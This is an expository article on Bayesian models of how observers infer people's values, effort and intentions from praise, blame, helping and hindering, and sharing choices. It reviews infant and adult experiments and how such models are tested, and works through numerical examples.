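# Inferring what people value from how others judge them: Bayesian models and experiments

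## How a judgment of someone can reveal what they value

In inference from social evaluation, people work out facts about someone from how others judge them. A social evaluation is any judgment of a person's act that others can perceive, such as praise, blame, punishment, reward or a show of disgust. These judgments depend on what the person did, what they were trying to do and how hard it was, so someone who hears only the judgment can often infer much about those things. Cognitive scientists describe this reasoning with Bayesian models, which update probabilities based on evidence. They test the models by comparing the predictions with people's answers about short stories and puzzles.

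*Inference from social evaluation* (Davis, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives a football example. Alice tells Bob only that the goalkeeper was to blame for her team's loss. Bob did not see the match, and Alice does not describe any of the shots, but he may well conclude that the goalkeeper let in an easy one. If she had told him only that the striker was to blame, he would have concluded that the striker missed an easy goal.

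The goalkeeper is the agent, whose act is judged. Alice is the evaluator, who judges it, and Bob is the observer, who learns of the judgment. The agent's values, abilities and beliefs lead to an act, and the act and its result lead the evaluator to praise or blame the agent. The observer sees only the praise or blame and reasons backward to what caused it.

Bob can do this because he and Alice roughly agree about what deserves blame. Davis and colleagues cite earlier research that found people blame someone more for a bad outcome if that person was more capable, tried less hard, knew more, meant it to happen, or had a closer relationship to whoever suffered. An observer who assigns blame in the same way can ask which circumstances would have led to the blame they heard.

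An observer may want to learn what happened, what the agent values, or what the evaluator values. Alice's remark is mostly evidence about what happened. It barely changes Bob's view of the goalkeeper's values, since nearly every goalkeeper wants to keep the ball out, and a fumbled save suggests poor skill or bad luck. If Alice had blamed the goalkeeper for strolling back to his line during an attack, Bob would have learned something about how much the match mattered to the goalkeeper.

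An observer can infer an evaluator's values from a judgment when the observer already knows what happened, or has reason to think the evaluator is partial. Davis and colleagues point out that parents tend to overpraise their children, so a mother's rave review leaves some doubt about how good the performance was. They also discuss a school shooting in the United States, which some people blame on the shooter's mental health and others on the availability of guns. A listener can infer from this what each of them wants changed. Judgments can also reveal beliefs, since someone who blames the wrong player for a defeat may have misunderstood whose contribution mattered. Judgments may even be part of how children acquire values. In *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, Kleiman-Weiner models a learner who uses both the actions and the judgments of other people to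 infer how they weigh the interests of family, friends and strangers.

The same judgment can have several explanations. Harsh blame could come from a careless agent, an unlucky one, or an evaluator with a grudge. To choose among these explanations, an observer needs a forward model, which is an account of how each hidden cause would have produced the blame.

### From values to acts

A second story from Davis and colleagues is simple enough to use in a calculation. Andrew did a group project with Amanda and George. The group got a failing grade, and Andrew blamed George more than Amanda. Asked who didn't try very hard, almost everyone will say George. The forward model behind that answer starts with a student deciding whether to work, before anyone is blamed.

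Economists and psychologists describe such decisions with a utility function. In Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, this is just an equation that takes the situation a person is in and returns a number for how much they value it. In the simplest version, the utility of an act is the reward of its result less the cost of carrying it out:

U(act) = R(result) − C(act)

When a choice affects other people, the reward has several parts. A person may put separate weights on their own payoff, someone else's payoff, and the gap between the two. These weights are the person's values, so inferring someone's values means estimating the weights.

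Suppose, for illustration, that an evening's work on the project takes 3 units of effort, and that the result is worth 5 units to a student who cares about the group's grade and 1 unit to a student who cares little. Subtracting the effort gives working a utility of +2 for the first student and −2 for the second, while an evening off has a utility of 0 for both. A student who perfectly maximized utility would always work if they cared about the grade and never work if they cared little.

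People are not that regular, and they don't know their own costs and rewards exactly. Modellers therefore usually assume that options with higher utility are more likely choices, but not certain ones. The common formula is the softmax rule:

P(act) = exp(U(act)/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(U(option)/τ) over all the options

Here exp is the exponential function and τ, the temperature, sets how random the choices are. With τ = 1, the caring student works with probability 0.88 and the other with probability 0.12. With τ = 4, the probabilities are closer, at 0.62 and 0.38. (In some papers, higher values of the parameter mean less randomness.) The randomness allows for human inconsistency, and it also matters for inference. Without it, a single evening off would prove that a student did not care, and no later evidence could change that conclusion.

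### From acts back to values

To go from the act to the values, the observer uses Bayes' rule:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses

P(hypothesis) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(evidence | hypothesis) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. If an observer thinks a student is equally likely to be caring or uncaring, and then sees the student take the evening off, the observer should put the probability that the student cares little at 0.88. That posterior can serve as the prior for the next evening, and a second evening off raises it to 0.98. If the observer thinks students are erratic, with τ = 4, the probability after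 the first evening off should be only 0.62.

This procedure is inverse planning, which means inferring an agent's beliefs and desires by asking which of them would have led a roughly rational agent to act that way. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares it to vision. Computer graphics produces an image from a scene, and vision recovers the scene from the image. Similarly, planning produces actions from goals, and an observer infers the goals from the actions. Many scenes could produce the same image and many goals the same movement, so both inferences depend on prior knowledge.

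Their experiments used animations of a dot, introduced as an alien, moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. The effort of each step was proportional to its length. A wall stood in the way in every maze, and in some it had a gap. When the alien went around a wall with a gap, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the goal on the far side that was easiest to reach through the gap, because an alien that wanted that goal would have taken the short cut. In mazes with a solid wall, the same path was not evidence against that goal. What an act reveals depends on what else the agent could have done, and this is just as true when the act is praise or blame.

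Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people reason this way about each other from early childhood. On their account, even young children assume that others choose what to do by setting expected rewards against expected costs, and that nobody pursues a plan whose costs exceed its rewards. It follows that a person who pays a cost must value the result at more than that cost. A student who gives up one evening at a cost of 3 must value the result at more than 3; if three evenings cost 9, a student who gives up all three must value it at more than 9. (With noisy choices these limits are soft, since people sometimes do things that are not worth it to them.)

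How much an act reveals about someone's values depends on how demanding it is, which matters for everything that evaluators praise or blame. A demanding act is strong evidence that the person values the result highly, while an easy act is compatible with almost any positive value. The reverse holds for refusals. Someone who declines an easy favour probably places little value on the result, but someone who declines a demanding one may still value it quite a lot.

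Children seem to follow this logic. In one experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The puppet had chosen each treat once, so a child who only counted choices would have found no preference. Five-year-olds concluded that the puppet preferred crackers, the treat it chose when distance could not explain the choice. In another experiment, two-year-olds watched one puppet work a toy on the first try and a second puppet succeed only after several attempts. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children judged the less competent puppet to be nicer, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort.

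Jara-Ettinger and colleagues intend this as a theory of how people think others act. Classical utility theory is known to mispredict some of what people actually do, so these inferences may be wrong in systematic ways. For example, a friend who fails to do a small favour may have wanted to help but planned badly, and an observer who assumes sensible planning will mistake the lapse for indifference.

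### From blame back to effort

Andrew's blame adds another link to the chain. The observer now sees neither George's evenings nor Amanda's, and has to reason from what Andrew said. Davis and colleagues reduce the problem to two hypotheses: either George made little effort and Amanda a lot, or the reverse. They give each a prior of 0.5. They then assume that Andrew would blame George more with probability 0.8 if George was the one who slacked, and with probability 0.3 if Amanda was. Bayes' rule gives

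(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.73

The paper gives 0.72, but the fraction comes to 0.727. The observer should be fairly confident that George was the one who made little effort.

With equal priors, the posterior depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods. If Andrew would have blamed George with probability 0.8 whatever had happened, his blame would provide no evidence and the posterior would stay at 0.5. The prior also affects the result. An observer who knew George as the harder worker, and thought there was only a 0.2 chance that he was the slacker, would raise that probability to 0.4 after hearing the same words.

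In this example, Davis and colleagues stop at inferring George's effort, but the illustrative utilities given earlier also let us infer his values. The probability that he cares little about the group's grade is 0.88 if he slacked and 0.12 if he worked. Weighting these by how likely he is to have slacked or worked gives an overall probability of 0.73 × 0.88 + 0.27 × 0.12, or about 0.67. The observer learns less about George's values than about his effort, because a student who cares can still have an idle week. Each uncertain step weakens the conclusion, and inferring what someone values normally takes more steps than inferring what happened.

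The same model can include Andrew's own motives. Suppose he bears George a grudge, so that he would blame even a hard-working George with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3. After hearing Andrew blame George, an observer who knows of the grudge should put the probability that George slacked at only 0.53. If another observer watched George work every evening and initially thought Andrew equally likely to be fair or to hold a grudge, the blame is evidence only about Andrew, and it raises the probability of a grudge from 0.5 to 0.7. An observer who knows neither man well has to consider both the possibility that George slacked and the possibility that Andrew holds a grudge.

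### How researchers test the models

The likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.3 are assumptions, and a model can produce almost any answer given the right assumptions. Researchers therefore need a way to tell whether a model captures how people reason.

The most common measure is the correlation between a model's predictions and people's average answers over a set of cases. It is 1 when the two rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. But high correlations are fairly easy to get. Baker and colleagues had 16 people judge 99 maze animations and correlated their ratings with the predictions of three planning models. The correlation was 0.82 for a model in which the agent keeps to a single goal, 0.93 for one that allows a stop on the way, and 0.97 for one in which the agent may change its mind. A crude heuristic that takes the goal to be whatever the agent has just moved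 towards reached 0.96. It gave much the same answers as the planning models on most of the animations, so the overall correlation could hardly distinguish them.

One set of trials did separate them. In these trials, the agent's latest steps fitted two goals equally well, but its earlier detour around the wall favoured one of them. People used the detour and rated that goal nearly twice as likely as the other. The heuristic, which uses only the last step, rated the two about equal. When the agent then turned decisively towards the other goal, people switched at once, but the single-goal model did not. Only the model with changeable goals matched both patterns well. These trials seem to support inverse planning better than the gap between 0.96 and 0.97 does, and similar trials are worth looking for whenever a study reports a high correlation.

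A model with more adjustable parameters will usually fit the data more closely, partly by fitting chance patterns. To correct for this, researchers use cross-validation, in which they fit the model to part of the data and score its predictions on the rest. For instance, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, fitted their models to all but one of the scenarios in an experiment and then predicted people's answers to the one left out.

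Researchers also test a model by removing a component, which produces an "ablated" or "lesioned" model, and checking whether the predictions get worse. If a model of blame includes both how sensible an act was and how much difference it made, versions with only one of these should do worse. If they don't, the extra component isn't needed. Averages can mislead, since a combined model may fit the group well even though each person attends to only one of the two. Davis and colleagues therefore also count how many participants each version fits best.

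Researchers can further check models of how people draw inferences from praise and blame by directly measuring how people assign praise and blame. Davis and colleagues asked some participants how much praise or blame an act deserved, and asked others to infer what had happened from the praise or blame alone. They fitted their models to the first group's answers, then ran the same models backwards to predict the second group's inferences. This left little to adjust beyond how words such as "low" and "high" translate into numbers, so successful predictions are harder to attribute to assumptions chosen for convenience.

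Even when a model fits people's answers well, the test may leave out part of the task. Chen and colleagues note that standard tests give the model a list of the agent's options, whereas in everyday life an observer has to think of the options first. A good fit also does not establish that people carry out the model's calculation. Stanley and colleagues present their model as a description of the problem an observer has to solve, without claiming that the brain literally follows the same steps. Davis and colleagues allow that their participants may have used simpler shortcuts.

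## Helping and hindering: from an act to a judgment of the actor

Before anyone can learn from praise or blame, an evaluator has to see what an agent did and judge the agent for it. Researchers often study this step with simple social acts, in which the agent helps or hinders another character in reaching a goal.

An action counts as help when an agent does it because it wants someone else to reach their goal. Evaluators can't recognise help by its appearance alone, because pushing someone towards a goal, clearing an obstacle or stepping aside could also be accidental or self-interested.

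### A weight on someone else's reward

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, build this wish into the agent's utility. In slightly simplified notation:

U(act) = ρ × E[reward to the other] − C(act)

The agent uses an expected value, E[ ], because it can't be sure what the other will do next. The weight ρ (rho) sets how much the agent cares about the other's reward compared with its own costs, and is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. An evaluator who sees only movements can infer ρ by inverse planning, just as an observer infers any other value.

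Suppose a boulder blocks a small character's way to a flower, which is worth 2 units to it. A larger agent can push the boulder aside at a cost of 1 or stay put at a cost of 0.1. (The costs are the ones Ullman and colleagues use, and so is the amount of randomness, equivalent to τ = 0.5 in the softmax rule. Their model plans over many steps, whereas this example has only one.) Moving the boulder has a utility of 1 × 2 − 1 = +1 for a helper with ρ = 1, −1 for an indifferent agent with ρ = 0, and −3 for a hinderer with ρ = −1. Staying put has a utility of −0.1 for all three. If the evaluator starts by thinking the three types equally likely, the results are:

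| Type of agent | Probability of moving the boulder | Posterior if the agent moves it | Posterior if the agent stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Indifferent | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Hinderer | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.51 |

Moving the boulder is good evidence of a wish to help. Leaving it nearly rules out a helper but does little to distinguish a hinderer from someone who doesn't care, because neither is likely to make the effort. But if the small character could easily walk round the boulder, moving it would bring no extra reward, so all three types would do it with probability 0.14 and the evaluator would learn nothing about ρ.

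Ullman and colleagues tested their model on 20 adults, who watched animations of a large agent and a small one in a maze containing a flower and a tree. The small agent always wanted one of the two objects. The large agent might want an object too, or want to help or hinder the small one. It could push the small agent around, and in half of the 24 scenarios it could also push a boulder. Each scenario had four stopping points, which made 96 clips, and after each clip the participants picked the goal they thought the large agent had.

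The alternative was a statistical model that predicted people's answers from ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and how it had just changed. Overall, the planning model correlated only slightly better with people's judgments than the cue model did (0.83 against 0.77), and the cue model was slightly better at identifying which object the large agent wanted. But the cue model was poor at distinguishing helping from hindering, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.73 for the planning model, and it often gave roughly even odds where people were sure. After being fitted to the scenarios without boulders, it also predicted people's judgments of those with boulders poorly, with a correlation of 0.42.

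The comparison somewhat favored the researchers' own model, because they picked the ten cues and gave their model ranges of parameter values that fitted well. Better-chosen cues would presumably perform better, but it is hard to think of one that covers both pushing someone onto a flower and getting out of their way.

People and the planning model also disagreed about a scenario in which the small agent was close to the flower, and the large agent came up behind, pushed it one step nearer and left. People took this as strong evidence of helping. The model did not, because a helper could have saved its effort and let the small agent finish alone. Ullman and colleagues also mention that people often help with goals they think are very unlikely to succeed, whereas a helper in the model acts only if there is some chance of a worthwhile reward. Evaluators may give more credit for trying to help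 than the model's utility function allows.

### Do infants judge helpers?

If this kind of evaluation is basic to human social life, it might appear very early. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character then pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the infants both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

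An infant could make this choice without thinking about anyone's intentions. Infants might like upward pushes, but only when the thing pushed seems alive, since they showed no such preference when the characters pushed an inanimate object. Or they might understand what the climber wants and like whoever brings it about, whether or not that character meant to.

In *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013) designed a puppet show to separate these explanations. A lion repeatedly reached through an opening in a wall and grasped one toy, say a duck rather than a flower. Doors then blocked the openings. One elephant lifted the door in front of the toy the lion had been grasping, another lifted the door in front of the other toy, and each time the lion went through and took the toy behind it. The elephants' movements were practically identical. Three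 groups of 30 ten-month-olds saw versions that differed in whether the lion had a choice of toys at the start and whether the elephants were there to see it.

In the full model, the infant assumes that an elephant infers the lion's preference from what it has seen, then tries to help, hinder or do neither. An elephant that never saw the lion choose doesn't know which toy the lion prefers, so its choice of door reveals nothing about its intentions. If the lion had only one toy to grasp, nobody can tell which toy it prefers, so the elephant's choice of door is again uninformative. One simpler model leaves out what the elephants know, and another treats any toy the lion has grasped as its goal. The table gives the share of infants that each model predicts will choose the elephant that opened the way to the familiar toy.

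| What happened first | Full model | Model without the elephants' knowledge | Model in which any grasped toy is the goal | Infants' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion chose between two toys, elephants present | about 75% | about 75% | about 80% | 24 of 30 |
| Lion chose between two toys, elephants absent | 50% | about 75% | about 80% | 14 of 30 |
| Lion had only one toy, elephants present | 50% | 50% | about 80% | 14 of 30 |

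The infants' choices follow the full model closely. Hamlin and colleagues calculated that the data were 187 times more probable under the full model than under the one without the elephants' knowledge. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, depends on an assumption about how strongly an infant's opinion of the elephants would affect its reach. When the researchers assumed only that a preference should push the share somewhere above one half, the factor fell to 5.8. Only the 30 infants in the condition with absent elephants affect this factor, because the two models make the same predictions for the others. So the experiment gives fairly strong evidence against the idea that infants rely on simple cues, but modest evidence that they keep track of what a helper knows. It also can't distinguish liking the helpful elephant from disliking the unhelpful one.

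### A large replication

Other laboratories had mixed results with the original finding. Woo and Spelke (2022) defend it in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*. They cite two failed replications, but also a meta-analysis by Margoni and Surian that found a significant overall preference for helpful characters, and 13 later studies with supporting evidence. They also cite Margoni and Shepperd's argument that chance would produce about this many failures if the preference is real and the samples are small.

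Lucca and colleagues then ran the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents, using a common, preregistered procedure (*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 2025). They tested 1,018 infants and analyzed data from 567, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. In the social condition, 49.34% chose the helper. In a control condition with an inanimate object instead of a climber, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other.

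Small samples can't explain this result. The social condition had roughly 300 infants, and if 60% of infants really preferred the helper, a sample of that size would almost never come out at 49%. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference in the hill experiment is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist. The hill is one scenario out of many, and evidence for early evaluation also comes from shows about opening boxes and returning balls, in which infants preferred the helpful characters. But much of that evidence comes from small samples too, and the hill was the best-known case.

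The replication did not include the lion and elephants, so the 2013 result so far rests only on its original 90 infants. But infants who don't prefer a character that helps another up a hill seem unlikely to work out whether an elephant knows which toy a lion likes. Infants under a year old may evaluate helpers in this way, but the evidence is much weaker than it looked ten years ago.

### Helpers who are mistaken

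In their own experiments, Woo and Spelke gave 15-month-olds a harder task. An agent with a false belief can intend to help and still produce the wrong outcome. In their show, a bear repeatedly went for one of two toys, each in its own box, while two rabbits watched. While the bear was away, a pair of hands swapped the toys. When the bear came back, one rabbit opened the box that now held the bear's toy, and the other opened the box that used to hold it.

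When the rabbits had watched the swap, the rabbit that opened the new box was being helpful, and 17 of 22 toddlers reached for it. When the rabbits had been offstage, they should have thought the toy was still in the old box, so the rabbit that opened the old box meant well, even though it gave the bear the wrong toy. In this case, 19 of 24 toddlers reached for that rabbit.

A second experiment, run over video calls with 48 toddlers, measured which rabbit they looked at. They spent 58% of their looking time on the well-meaning rabbit when the rabbits had seen the swap and 57% when they had not. In the false-belief condition, however, the well-meaning rabbit also copied the bear by opening the box that the bear had always gone to. Infants are known to like imitators, so this could explain their preference. In the third experiment, with 24 toddlers, the hands swapped the toys while the rabbits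 watched and swapped them back after the rabbits had left, so that the well-meaning rabbit opened a box the bear had never used. Toddlers still spent more time looking at that rabbit (58%).

The imitation control is convincing, and three experiments gave consistent results. But the looking preferences are modest, and Woo and Spelke acknowledge that other researchers have often failed to replicate earlier evidence that toddlers understand false beliefs. They suggest that toddlers track beliefs better when the beliefs matter for how one character treats another. This is plausible, but the experiments had no non-social comparison. It is also puzzling that later, when children under four answer questions aloud, they tend to condemn anyone who causes a bad outcome, including people who meant well.

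### Whether the help made a difference

Adults' judgments of helping and hindering certainly depend on intentions, but not only on intentions. *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2026) gives the example of a young child who wants to help with the grocery shopping but slows it down. An evaluator who considers only the child's intention will recognize the wish to help but miss that the child didn't help. To see that, the evaluator has to make a counterfactual comparison between what happened and what would have happened without the child.

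The same researchers had already built a model with both parts in *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences* (2023). A red character has ten time steps to reach a star on a grid. A blue character, the agent, can push or pull boxes and wants to help or hinder Red. The model infers Blue's intention much as Ullman and colleagues do, from a positive or negative weight on Red's reward. It then takes Blue out of the grid and simulates Red's attempt 1,000 times, with a small chance at each step that Red stalls. The proportion of successes estimates how likely Red would have been to succeed alone. The judgment is a weighted sum:

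Responsibility = α + β₁ × Counterfactual + β₂ × Intention

Here α is a constant, and β₁ and β₂ are the weights on the two parts. The model scores both parts relative to the actual outcome, so an intention to hinder raises Blue's responsibility for a failure and lowers it for a success.

In the first experiment, 200 adults in four groups of 50 watched 24 of these episodes. The first group judged whether Red would have succeeded without Blue, the second what Blue intended, the third how much effort Blue made, and the fourth how responsible Blue was for the result. The model's simulated counterfactuals correlated with the first group's judgments at 0.95, and its inferred intentions correlated with the second group's at 0.97. The researchers then used the other three groups' average answers to predict the fourth group's judgments of responsibility. Predictions based on counterfactuals alone correlated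 with those judgments at 0.82, predictions based on intentions alone at 0.84, and predictions based on both at 0.94. The correlation was 0.82 for counterfactuals and effort together, and 0.48 for a model based on visible features, such as the number of steps and how far boxes moved.

The combined model also gave the best fit for 38 of the 50 participants who judged responsibility. The model with only counterfactuals fit best for six, the one with counterfactuals and effort for four, and the one with only intentions for two.

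Individual episodes show the two parts more clearly. In one, Blue pushed a box into Red's way when another box already blocked the star. Blue made little effort and probably no difference, yet people held Blue very responsible for Red's failure because Blue so clearly wanted to hinder Red. In two other episodes, Blue seemed equally keen to help and worked equally hard, but in one a missing wall meant Red could have reached the star alone. People gave Blue less credit for that success.

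An agent can also affect another agent's success without moving any objects. In the second experiment, Red could infer Blue's intentions and plan around them. In one episode, Blue walked up to a box as if to pull it aside, Red set off towards the expected opening, and Blue then left the box where it was. Red had to turn back and ran out of time. The 2023 model again matched people's judgments, in a new group of 200 adults. In the 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues give Blue a separate weight for how it wants to appear, so that it can aim to hinder Red while looking helpful. Evaluators who see such an agent early on may badly misjudge it.

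Because the weighted sum combines intention with the difference made, an observer who hears only that Blue was very responsible for Red's failure can't tell whether Blue meant to hinder Red, made a large difference, or both. If the observer then learns that Red would have failed anyway, most of the blame must come from Blue's intention, so the observer should become more confident that Blue meant harm. If the observer instead learns that Red would have succeeded easily without Blue, the blame is weaker evidence of a bad intention.

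### Inferring friendship from shared opinions

Infants may draw some conclusions from other people's evaluations before they can talk. Liberman, Kinzler and Woodward (2014), in *Friends or Foes*, showed nine-month-olds a video of two adults tasting two foods. Each adult liked one food and disliked the other, saying "Ooh" or "Ew". Half of the infants in the main condition saw the adults agree about the foods, and the other half saw them disagree. The infants then saw the adults either greet each other warmly or turn away with crossed arms.

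Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. Those who had seen the adults agree looked longer at the unfriendly meeting (9.7 seconds, against 7.8 for the friendly one), and 12 of 16 showed this pattern. Those who had seen them disagree looked longer at the friendly meeting (10.4 seconds against 6.7), and 15 of 16 did so. The infants seem to have expected people with the same tastes to get along.

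The infants might merely have noticed that the adults made matching sounds. In a control condition with 32 more infants, the adults made the same patterns of sounds, but each ate only from her own bowl, so they never judged the same food. Looking times showed no reliable difference. Liberman and colleagues recognise that the control is not perfect, because each adult now both liked and disliked the food in her bowl, which infants may have found incoherent.

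These opinions were about food rather than anyone's conduct, and with 16 infants in each group, the result needs the same caution as the early hill experiments. But the infants faced a simple version of the observer's task. They saw two people's evaluations and had to infer how the two would treat each other, which neither person had shown them.

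## Splitting money and sharing food: values inferred from choices

In Ullman and colleagues' model, helpers and hinderers differ only in ρ, the weight they place on someone else's reward. People also care about how their own share compares with someone else's, and they treat friends differently from strangers. Several research groups have tried to measure these weights and to find out how well observers can estimate them from choices alone. Their results give a baseline for cases in which an observer hears a judgment but never sees the choice.

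### Four weights

Economists often measure regard for others with the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split some money and the other has no say. Stanley and colleagues use a version with only two options. Each option gives a number of points to the chooser and a number to the other player. Because the other player can't bargain or retaliate within the round, the choice should mostly reflect how the chooser values the two outcomes. Leaving out some exponents, their utility function is:

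U(option) = s × own points + a × other's points − b × points behind − h × points ahead

"Points behind" is how much less the chooser gets than the other player, and "points ahead" is how much more. Only one of the two can be above zero. The weight s is self-interest, a is altruism, b is dislike of being behind and h is dislike of being ahead. Economists often call b envy and h guilt, although h applies even to people who have done nothing wrong. All four weights can be negative. A chooser with a negative a likes the other player to get less, and one with a negative h enjoys being ahead.

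Suppose a chooser can take 5 points and leave the other player 1, or take 4 and leave 4. An observer considers four equally likely types of chooser, all with s = 1, and sees the chooser pick the equal split. With τ = 1 in the softmax rule, the update looks like this:

| Type of chooser | Utility of 5 and 1 | Utility of 4 and 4 | Probability of choosing 4 and 4 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested (other weights 0) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
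| Altruistic (a = 0.8) | 5.8 | 7.2 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Dislikes being ahead (h = 0.6) | 2.6 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Competitive (a = −0.4) | 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The equal split is evidence against selfishness and spite, but it doesn't distinguish altruism from a dislike of being ahead. Suppose the chooser next picks between two options that could distinguish them: 3 points each, or 3 for themselves and 5 for the other player. The altruist picks the second option with probability 0.83, while someone who only dislikes being ahead has no reason to prefer either. If the chooser gives the other player 5, the probability of altruism rises to 0.54. If the chooser leaves both at 3, it falls to 0.18, and dislike of being ahead becomes the best explanation. These motives are hard to tell apart in games where people divide a fixed sum, because until the shares are equal, each point given away both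 helps the other player and narrows the gap.

Stanley and colleagues' Utility Bayesian Model makes the same kind of update over a continuous range of weights. The observer starts with a bell curve for each weight and revises the probability of every combination of weights after each choice. A choice between identical options leaves these probabilities unchanged, and a high-stakes choice usually changes them more than a low-stakes one.

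Stanley and colleagues first tried the model on 945 pairs of artificial players. After 24 rounds, the predictors' estimates of altruism correlated at 0.89 with the choosers' true values. The correlation was lower, around 0.8, when the choosers were erratic. So an observer who knows the right utility function can learn a good deal about someone's altruism from about two dozen choices.

### Types of people or degrees of motive

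In everyday talk, people sort each other into types, such as selfish and generous. To test whether observers reason this way, Stanley and colleagues had 83 people predict the choices of four computer-controlled characters. One valued both players' points equally, one valued only its own, one wanted more for itself and less for the other player, and one wanted less for itself. On each of 160 trials, participants watched a character make a choice and then predicted its choice in another game, without learning whether they were right.

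The researchers scored each model by its negative log-likelihood. This measures how improbable people's answers were under the model, summed over all the predictions, so lower scores are better.

| Model of the observer | Score |
|---|---|
| Utility Bayesian Model | 5,811 |
| Best model with a few types | about 8,500 |
| Keeps its first beliefs and never learns | 10,684 |
| Uses only the latest choice | 12,058 |
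| Two types, good and evil | 14,640 |
| Three types: altruistic, selfish and competitive | 16,905 |
| The four types actually in the experiment | 17,381 |

The second row comes from a search through more than 15,000 models. Stanley and colleagues laid a five-by-five grid over the possible weights on a person's own points and the other person's. They tested every set of three or four positions on the grid as a set of types, along with a sample of larger sets. None did nearly as well as the continuous model, even though the characters belonged to four types.

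The lower rows are less informative than they look. Stanley and colleagues report a score of 13,272 for random guessing, but a model that gave every answer a probability of one half would score about 9,200 (83 people × 160 predictions × 0.693). All the models from the third row down do worse than that, which means they often gave high probabilities to answers people didn't choose. The researchers also chose the priors of the last three models by hand, without fitting them to the participants. The only serious rival to the Utility Bayesian Model is the best model with types. On average (using the geometric mean), it gave people's answers a probability of about 0.53, against 0.65 for the Utility Bayesian Model, which is a large difference over 13,280 predictions. The scores don't penalise adjustable parameters, but the researchers also fitted the best type model to each person separately, and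 this barely improved its score.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that observers can think in degrees rather than types when they see many choices by the same few characters. It covered only two of the four weights, and Stanley and colleagues accept that people may fall back on types when they have less information. Someone who hears a single remark about a stranger has much less information than the observers in this experiment had.

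### What choosers want and what others expect

In a second experiment, 73 students played against each other in groups of four to eight, alternating between choosing and predicting each other's choices. Each payoff was a random number from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different games. Players had eight seconds to respond, and after each prediction they saw what the other player had chosen. Because everyone both chose and predicted, Stanley and colleagues could compare the weights that fitted people's choices with the weights people expected others to have.

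They first tried 526 utility functions to find the one that best described the data. The best had the four weights above and three exponents, which let large differences count more or less than in proportion to their size. It fitted the data much better than the standard formulas in economics. But a function that compares each payoff with the midpoint of 3 fitted 37 of the 73 players better, so the search didn't find one formula that suits everyone.

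| Weight | Average among choosers | What predictors expected at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Other's points | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Dislike of being behind | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.26 | −0.04 |

Predictors knew that people mostly look after themselves, but underestimated how strongly. They wrongly expected people to mind being behind and to be roughly indifferent to being ahead, whereas 68% of the choosers disliked being ahead more than being behind. A person's own weights barely predicted the weights they expected in others, so the predictors don't seem to have projected their own motives onto other people.

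Stanley and colleagues report that choosers weighted their own points about nine times as heavily as the other player's. This figure is the average ratio among the 30 choosers who remained after the researchers excluded people with negative weights. A third of all choosers had a negative weight on the other player's points. An average of ratios can be misleading, because a few people who care almost nothing about the other player have enormous ratios. Among the same 30 people, self-interest made up 75.5% of the two weights combined on average, a ratio of about three to one. The ratio also depends on the size of the point difference, because choosers responded more than proportionally to large effects on the other player. With the average exponents, a ratio of nine for a one-point difference falls to about 4.4 for a four-point difference.

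The finding about inequality also calls for caution because most earlier studies found that people mind being behind more than being ahead. Stanley and colleagues attribute the difference to those studies' narrower games and simpler formulas, which could have hidden the dislike of being ahead. But their own players knew they might meet again, so some may have avoided getting ahead in the hope of kinder treatment later. The players were also students taking part for course credit, and may have lost very little by giving away points. In simulations of choosers with known weights, the estimated weights correlated with the true ones at 0.86 for altruism but only 0.60 for dislike of being ahead. The average estimates showed little bias, so the group result is more trustworthy than any one person's estimate.

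If the finding holds up, observers start with a mistaken prior about a common motive. Someone who sees a colleague turn down a bonus that others didn't get may look for a hidden advantage, when the colleague dislikes having more than others.

### Small courtesies

In everyday life, evidence of what someone values comes more often from a small courtesy, such as leaving the last window seat on a bus, than from dozens of decisions about points. Isaac Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, studied what observers learn from choices like these, in which the agent picks something for themselves and affects what is left for someone else.

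In a typical trial, Ann takes two treats from a box of two brownies and two cupcakes, and Ben gets the rest. (The names are for illustration.) Ann's utility is a weighted sum of her own reward and the reward she expects Ben to get:

U(choice) = w₁ × Ann's reward + w₂ × E[Ben's reward]

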